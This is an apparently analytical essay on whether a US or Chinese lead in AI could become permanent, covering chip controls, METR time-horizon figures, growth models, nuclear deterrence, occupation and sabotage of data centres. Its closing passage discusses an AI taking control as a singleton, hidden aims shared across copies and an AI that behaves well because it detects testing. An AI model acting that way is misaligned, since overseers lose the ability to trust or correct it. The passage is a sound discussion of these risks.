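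Anthropic seems right about the controls' effect on quantity, and Chinese executives name the chip shortage as their main constraint. But the controls have not kept the best Chinese models far behind. The United States has more control here than it had over China's earlier growth, yet it still depends on Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies and their governments.

### What a lead of three months is worth

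A lead of three months sounds trivial beside the decades in which scholars measured the American lead over China in the 1990s, but AI improves much faster than economies grow. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, in terms of how long a skilled person would take. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If the follower is L months behind, the leader can therefore complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

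2^(L / 3.6).

At this rate, a leader three months ahead can handle tasks 2^0.83, or about 1.8, times as long as a follower can, and a leader twelve months ahead can handle tasks 2^3.33, or about 10, times as long. If the leader can handle tasks of 27 hours, as the best public models now can, a follower three months behind can handle tasks of about 15 hours, and one a year behind can handle tasks of less than three.

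The table applies the formula to the leads discussed above. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, METR's older estimate as given in the early 2026 post *METR Time Horizons*.

| Lead | Basis | Factor if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka's gap on a general index | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6.5 months | Barry's gap on cyber tasks | 3.5 | 1.9 |
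| 12 months | Anthropic's lower target | 10 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | Anthropic's upper target | 100 | 11 |

Anthropic's plan would therefore turn a factor of about two into a factor of 10 to 100 if the current pace lasts, which is a large assumption. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic instead found that AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, the same three-month lead would give a factor of 3.2.

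The sum also assumes that leader and follower improve at the same rate along the same path. Raschka's index differs from METR's set of tasks, so a model three months behind on one may be eight months behind on the other. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers. Models did worse when METR tested their judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI and that its staff found none of the results useful.

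Finally, a task ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as valuable, let alone worth ten times the military power. If both countries' models can find the flaw in a power station's software, it hardly matters that one of them can do a much harder task. But if only the leader's model can find it, a twofold lead in task length could be decisive for a few months.

### Objections to racing for a longer lead

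Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also works on AI safety, calls the entente strategy a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because he thinks the United States and China would both lose if either built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. Nobody knows how to control such AI, he argues. He would let companies build any "tool AI" that meets national safety standards, like those for drugs and aircraft, and hold back general AI until its makers can show with numbers that it is safe. The United States and China would each adopt such rules for their own protection, then press other countries to follow.

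Amodei accepts that AI could escape human control but thinks the danger is manageable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he argues that if companies in democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on. Tegmark's plan depends on Chinese leaders sharing his fear, though not on their generosity. Both men think a close race is dangerous. Amodei's remedy is for the United States to pull further ahead, but that gives China a reason to hurry, and the race is already close, with a lead of only a few months.

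Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, doubts that either country will win. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre count at least five races, including those to put AI to use in the economy and in national security. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American companies ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese companies ahead in spreading cheaper models abroad and in applying AI to factories and machines. China's price advantage is shrinking among the most advanced models. Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol. Kahl's broader forecast fits the evidence well, especially China's strength in manufacturing.

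In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, a podcast interview from June 2026, the writer Sebastian Mallaby recalls that some early AI researchers hoped a single laboratory would develop the technology slowly on behalf of humanity. Competition instead produced "the opposite of the singleton scenario". Mallaby thinks a rough balance between the United States and China might even be stabilising, since the only country to use nuclear weapons did so when no other had them. He worries less about China than about other actors, and would give up some chip restrictions if China agreed to help keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. He warned that China would soon match Mythos and release the result for free, and GLM-5.3 appeared within three months. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba before they reached nuclear parity, so the precedent is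 less comforting than he suggests.

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen go furthest, arguing in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* that the United States can safely let China become an AI power. In their view, nuclear deterrence protects the American homeland, so a gap between the two countries matters only if it becomes large enough to threaten that protection. They would put less effort into holding China back and more into data centres, energy and supply chains, and they would cut military commitments abroad. Their argument is more reassuring about invasion than about cyberattacks, which nuclear weapons have not deterred. It also leaves the problem of Taiwan, whose chip factories American AI would still depend on.

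## Whether an AI lead could last where the lead of 1991 did not

In 2014 Bostrom called the kind of lead that could produce a singleton a "decisive strategic advantage". A country, company or other actor has one if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition that Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes. The United States never had such an advantage after 1991. Russia could destroy American cities, China was free to grow, and people in the countries the United States occupied could refuse to cooperate. A leader in AI would face the same limits except where AI removed them, and it might remove only some.

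### A lead that widens by itself

China gained on the United States after 1991 partly because copying existing methods is faster than inventing new ones. In the Forethought paper, Tom Davidson describes how AI could make the leader grow faster than its followers. A rich country can't currently turn extra output into extra workers quickly, but it could if AI and robots were able to do nearly all work. It could use its output to buy more machine workers, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect this.

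In a simple version of his model, output Y grows according to

dY/dt = Y².

Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate equals Y, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. An economy that starts at Y₀ then reaches

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − Y₀t).

The table follows a leader that starts at 2 and a laggard that starts at 1.

| Time | Leader | Laggard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
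| 0.2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

If both economies had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2. Here the laggard follows the leader's path exactly, half a unit of time later, but as growth speeds up, that same delay leaves its output further and further behind. The formula makes the leader's output infinite at time 0.5, so it can only describe a period of fast growth before energy, land or something else runs short.

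In Davidson's more realistic example, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 percent a year. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy becomes 128 times as large as its rival's.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States 72 percent. The comparison is loose, since Britain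 started from 1 percent and took four centuries. Davidson also points out that the United States and its main allies already produce just over half of world output, though well under half at purchasing power parity.

He finds the objection that laggards can copy the leader fairly convincing. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might show engineers in Germany how to build better robots with the machines they already have, and the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that made Americans richer.

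Some people reply that automated research would leak much less than human research, because few people would know anything worth passing on if AIs did the work inside a data centre. Copying might also be too slow. If the leader made a hundred years of ordinary progress in one year, a rival whose engineers needed a year to take apart and reproduce a product would finish a century behind at the ordinary pace.

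This reply is strong if the laggards have only human engineers, but much weaker if they have good AI of their own. In 2026 they do, since anyone can download a model only months behind the best ones. For now, the American experience with China still applies. It would stop applying if AI progress sped up greatly while the laggards stayed the same number of months behind, and if the leading companies kept their best models for themselves. American economic growth far above its usual 2 or 3 percent a year would also be a sign that it no longer applied.

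Even a very large economic lead might be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of technologies to invent and others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that captured most of the rest would have more energy than its rivals could ever get on Earth. The United States had no comparable resources it could take in 1991.

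### Finding submarines and missiles on trucks

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that wealth alone would not let a country leading in AI give orders to a nuclear power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington can't force Moscow to give up anything it considers vital. To coerce a nuclear rival, the leading country would need AI that enabled it to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be fired, block the orders to launch them, or shoot down the ones that survived.

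Missile submarines are the hardest part of this problem. AI could combine faint clues, such as sounds, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight surface wake that radar satellites can sometimes detect. Pimpale (2026) says in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that satellites shining lasers into the sea could also find even a stationary submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow it. Asia Times reports that David Stupples, an engineering professor in London, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s.

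Two recent journal studies disagree about whether new technology will threaten missile submarines. In one of them, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that detection would improve only if AI were used to process recordings from passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. He expects the improvement to be gradual and considers a threat to the submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades.

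*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) argues that new sensors will protect submarines more than they endanger them. Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, where mines, aircraft and other submarines can attack anyone who comes looking for them. They can install and maintain sensors in these waters much more easily than the United States can. Nuclear submarines are also already so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, and Stefanick thinks no amount of computing can fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean.

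Sanchez and Stefanick are more convincing about what sensors can detect. But Pimpale relies less on new physics than on cost, because he expects AI to make huge numbers of satellites and drones affordable. Stefanick accepts that the Russian and Chinese submarines the United States would have to find are easier to detect than its own, which is one reason those submarines stay close to home.

But finding most of them would not be enough. Asia Times mentions Chinese articles claiming that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, caution that this would take several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data about each target. Suppose that the claim is true anyway and that a country has ten submarines at sea. If each one's fate is independent of the others', the chance that at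 least one escapes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

AI is better suited to finding missiles on trucks. The United States collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software could search them for launchers, whose shape and speed are well known. This would greatly reduce the area an attacker had to destroy. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that do not require AI as good as the attacker's. It can hang netting over roads, build decoys and drive the trucks faster, and in a crisis it can shoot at the satellites.

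Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system like President Trump's Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion, almost seven times his own figure. About $730 billion would go on interceptors in orbit that could destroy only about ten missiles, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the system would need 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. The Pentagon would have to replace nearly 1,600 of them every year, because they would fly low enough for the thin air to drag them down.

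That comes to $73 billion for each missile in an attack. Pimpale is right that the leader could win this contest if interceptors became cheaper than missiles. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, but on these figures that would only lower the price to about $7 billion, which is still many times the cost of a missile.

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way AI could disrupt a rival's command networks, and the hardest to assess. Governments protect these networks with several independent systems, some of which hardly use computers. An attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. Even cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the country is destroyed.

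All these methods would have to work at the same time, on the first attempt and without a rehearsal. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would need to be sure enough to launch hundreds of warheads.

Very fast progress in AI is the main reason to doubt that deterrence would hold, because one country's abilities could improve faster than its rivals can protect their weapons. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites going up and would have years to respond, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in the software that analyzes images the United States already has.

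Nuclear weapons therefore seem likely to limit an AI leader as they limited the United States, at least through the next decade or so. The best evidence against this would be a navy that could follow every one of a rival's missile submarines for months, or interceptors that cost less than the missiles they stop. Outsiders would have trouble seeing either, but could more easily notice Russia or China becoming nervous, for example by keeping more missiles on the road or preparing to launch on warning.

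Such precautions could make war more likely even if deterrence survived. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and officers who can fire on their own authority can make mistakes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give the danger to nuclear stability as one reason not to race to build advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the superpowers spent decades working out imperfect ways to manage the risk of nuclear war, and have no equivalent for AI more advanced than people.

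### Replacing soldiers and officials

By the US Army's rule for sizing forces, Afghanistan needed 580,000 soldiers and police in 2011, and many of those on the payroll did not exist. AI could have helped with several of the failures in Afghanistan. Human advisers went home after a year and took their knowledge of the district with them, but an AI adviser would have stayed. It could have spoken Pashto, checked soldiers' faces against the payroll, and noticed that Kabul Bank's owners were lending its money to themselves. It might also have told the coalition that the people Governor Sherzai called Taliban were often his rivals.

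Better information would not have solved the political problems. American officials knew why the police had arrested President Karzai's aide, but they could not keep him in jail. They also knew the Taliban's leaders were in Pakistan. Acting on either fact would have meant quarrelling with a government Washington depended on.

An occupier with enough capable machines might be able to rule without local governments or popular support. Robots could guard roads and search houses. AI could watch everyone's movements and messages, so the police would need fewer villagers willing to report a man burying a bomb. Forethought mentions that a small group that had seized power could use obedient AIs to automate a government. Bostrom thought that surveillance, including reliable lie detection, might let a singleton prevent internal challenges forever.

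AI seems more likely to reduce the difficulty of occupying other countries than to weaken any other limit on American power. Occupations failed largely because they needed the cooperation of many people, and machines could do much of what those people did. Occupying a place with machines would be easier in a city full of cameras and phones than in rural Helmand, and easier for a dictatorship than for a democracy, whose courts and voters might object. The machines would also have to be cheap and hard to destroy, since insurgents would attack them.

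Good evidence that AI had removed this limit would be a government that collected taxes and settled disputes for years in a hostile district with only a few of its own people there. No government has done this. A drone campaign would not show that the limit was gone, because the United States could already kill people from the air in 2001.

### Sabotage before the lead is secure

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that no country could safely bid for AI dominance, because rivals would sabotage its AI projects before it became unbeatable. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction.

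The sabotage could begin with spying and with hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a rival could attack a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that great powers are already in this position. They want governments to make the situation more stable by explaining to each other what would provoke an attack, and by building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

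The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because a country with a second-strike force can wait until bombs land and it knows it is under attack. Under this scheme, a country has to act beforehand, on a guess about how close its rival is to a dangerous breakthrough. Critics doubt that it could judge this well, since the breakthrough might come from a new idea that satellites can't see. A company can also keep copies of its work and train models in several places, so one attack might set it back only weeks. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre could also start the war the scheme is supposed to prevent.

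Pimpale expects sabotage to work only if it comes early, because a leader far enough ahead will already have trained the AI it needs. He considers two other responses. A lagging country could build more missiles and submarines, though a leader with cheap AI labour might be able to counter them for less than they cost. The laggard could also propose a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. But he sees little reason for the leader to sign one if the laggard alone would gain.

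The United States has more experience carrying out sabotage than suffering it. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Bombing in 2025 and 2026 did far more damage but left the future of Iran's nuclear program unsettled, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

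Rivals' behaviour after 1991 is a poor guide to how they would respond to an AI lead that was about to become permanent. China could wait thirty years because its position improved every year, but a country that expected to fall further behind each month would have reason to act at once. For now China is only a few months behind, so it has little reason to risk such action. If governments began to fear a permanent lead, they might openly threaten rivals' data centres, or guard their own as carefully as missile bases.

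### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and did not want to be the aggressor in a new war. This is some evidence that a country can hold a great advantage without using it to dominate. But the advantage was limited, because the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response to an attack.

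AI could weaken some of the practical pressures that encouraged American restraint after 1991. Voters may care less about a distant war if only machines fight in it, and leaders have fewer people to persuade if they need fewer soldiers and officials.

The United States might still find it hard to choose economic dominance. Davidson notes that cutting off trade with democratic countries to outgrow them would conflict with values many Americans hold and make Americans poorer for a time. He thinks a group that had taken power in a coup might do it, and that an alliance of democracies might cut off trade with authoritarian countries to outgrow them.

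Members of such an alliance would have reason to fear that the others would later exclude them. If a hundred people had equal shares of the world economy, 51 of them could trade only among themselves and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold the alliance together, and that a single country would avoid the problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away. Relying on a shared ideology is optimistic, given how often American allies pursued their own policies when they all faced the Soviet Union.

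American restraint is therefore only a weak reason to expect restraint from an AI leader. American leaders needed millions of people to go along with them, and their example would be less relevant the fewer people an AI leader needed. One test is whether Washington would forbid its own companies to sell their best AI even to friendly countries. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell better chips to China suggests it would not.

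### Who would hold the lead

The American lead of 1991 belonged to a state, but companies own the leading AI models. Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined.

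Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion would need nine doublings to pass it, since 2^9 = 512. If it had nine months before competitors caught up, its machines would have to double in number every month. Davidson originally expected the early doublings to take about a year each. At that pace, the company would need nearly nine years even if no one else built anything. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because the company's AI might improve enormously before its competitors caught up.

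A company would find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals, because one management could decide what to sell. But it would depend on a government for protection, permits and electricity, and that government would have strong reasons to step in before the company became the more powerful of the two. The American record gives little guidance on such a contest, since no American company after 1991 came close to rivalling the federal government in power. It would be a bad sign if a government could no longer inspect or overrule a company because government work relied on that company's AI.

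The AI itself could also end up in control. Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine ruling as a singleton might enforce only a few background rules and otherwise leave people to run their own affairs, so that they would hardly notice it. All the plans for an American or democratic lead assume that the AI will do what its owners want.

The United States had a milder version of this problem in Kabul and Baghdad, where it relied on allies who had their own aims and knew it could not easily replace them. A government that handed its army, research and administration to AI would depend on that AI far more. It could copy an obedient AI a million times and have officials more loyal than any empire ever had, but if the AI had hidden aims, every copy might share them. Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of loyalty if the AI could tell it was being tested. A method for reading an AI's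 aims from its internal workings would provide stronger evidence, and researchers could check the method on models they had trained to deceive them.
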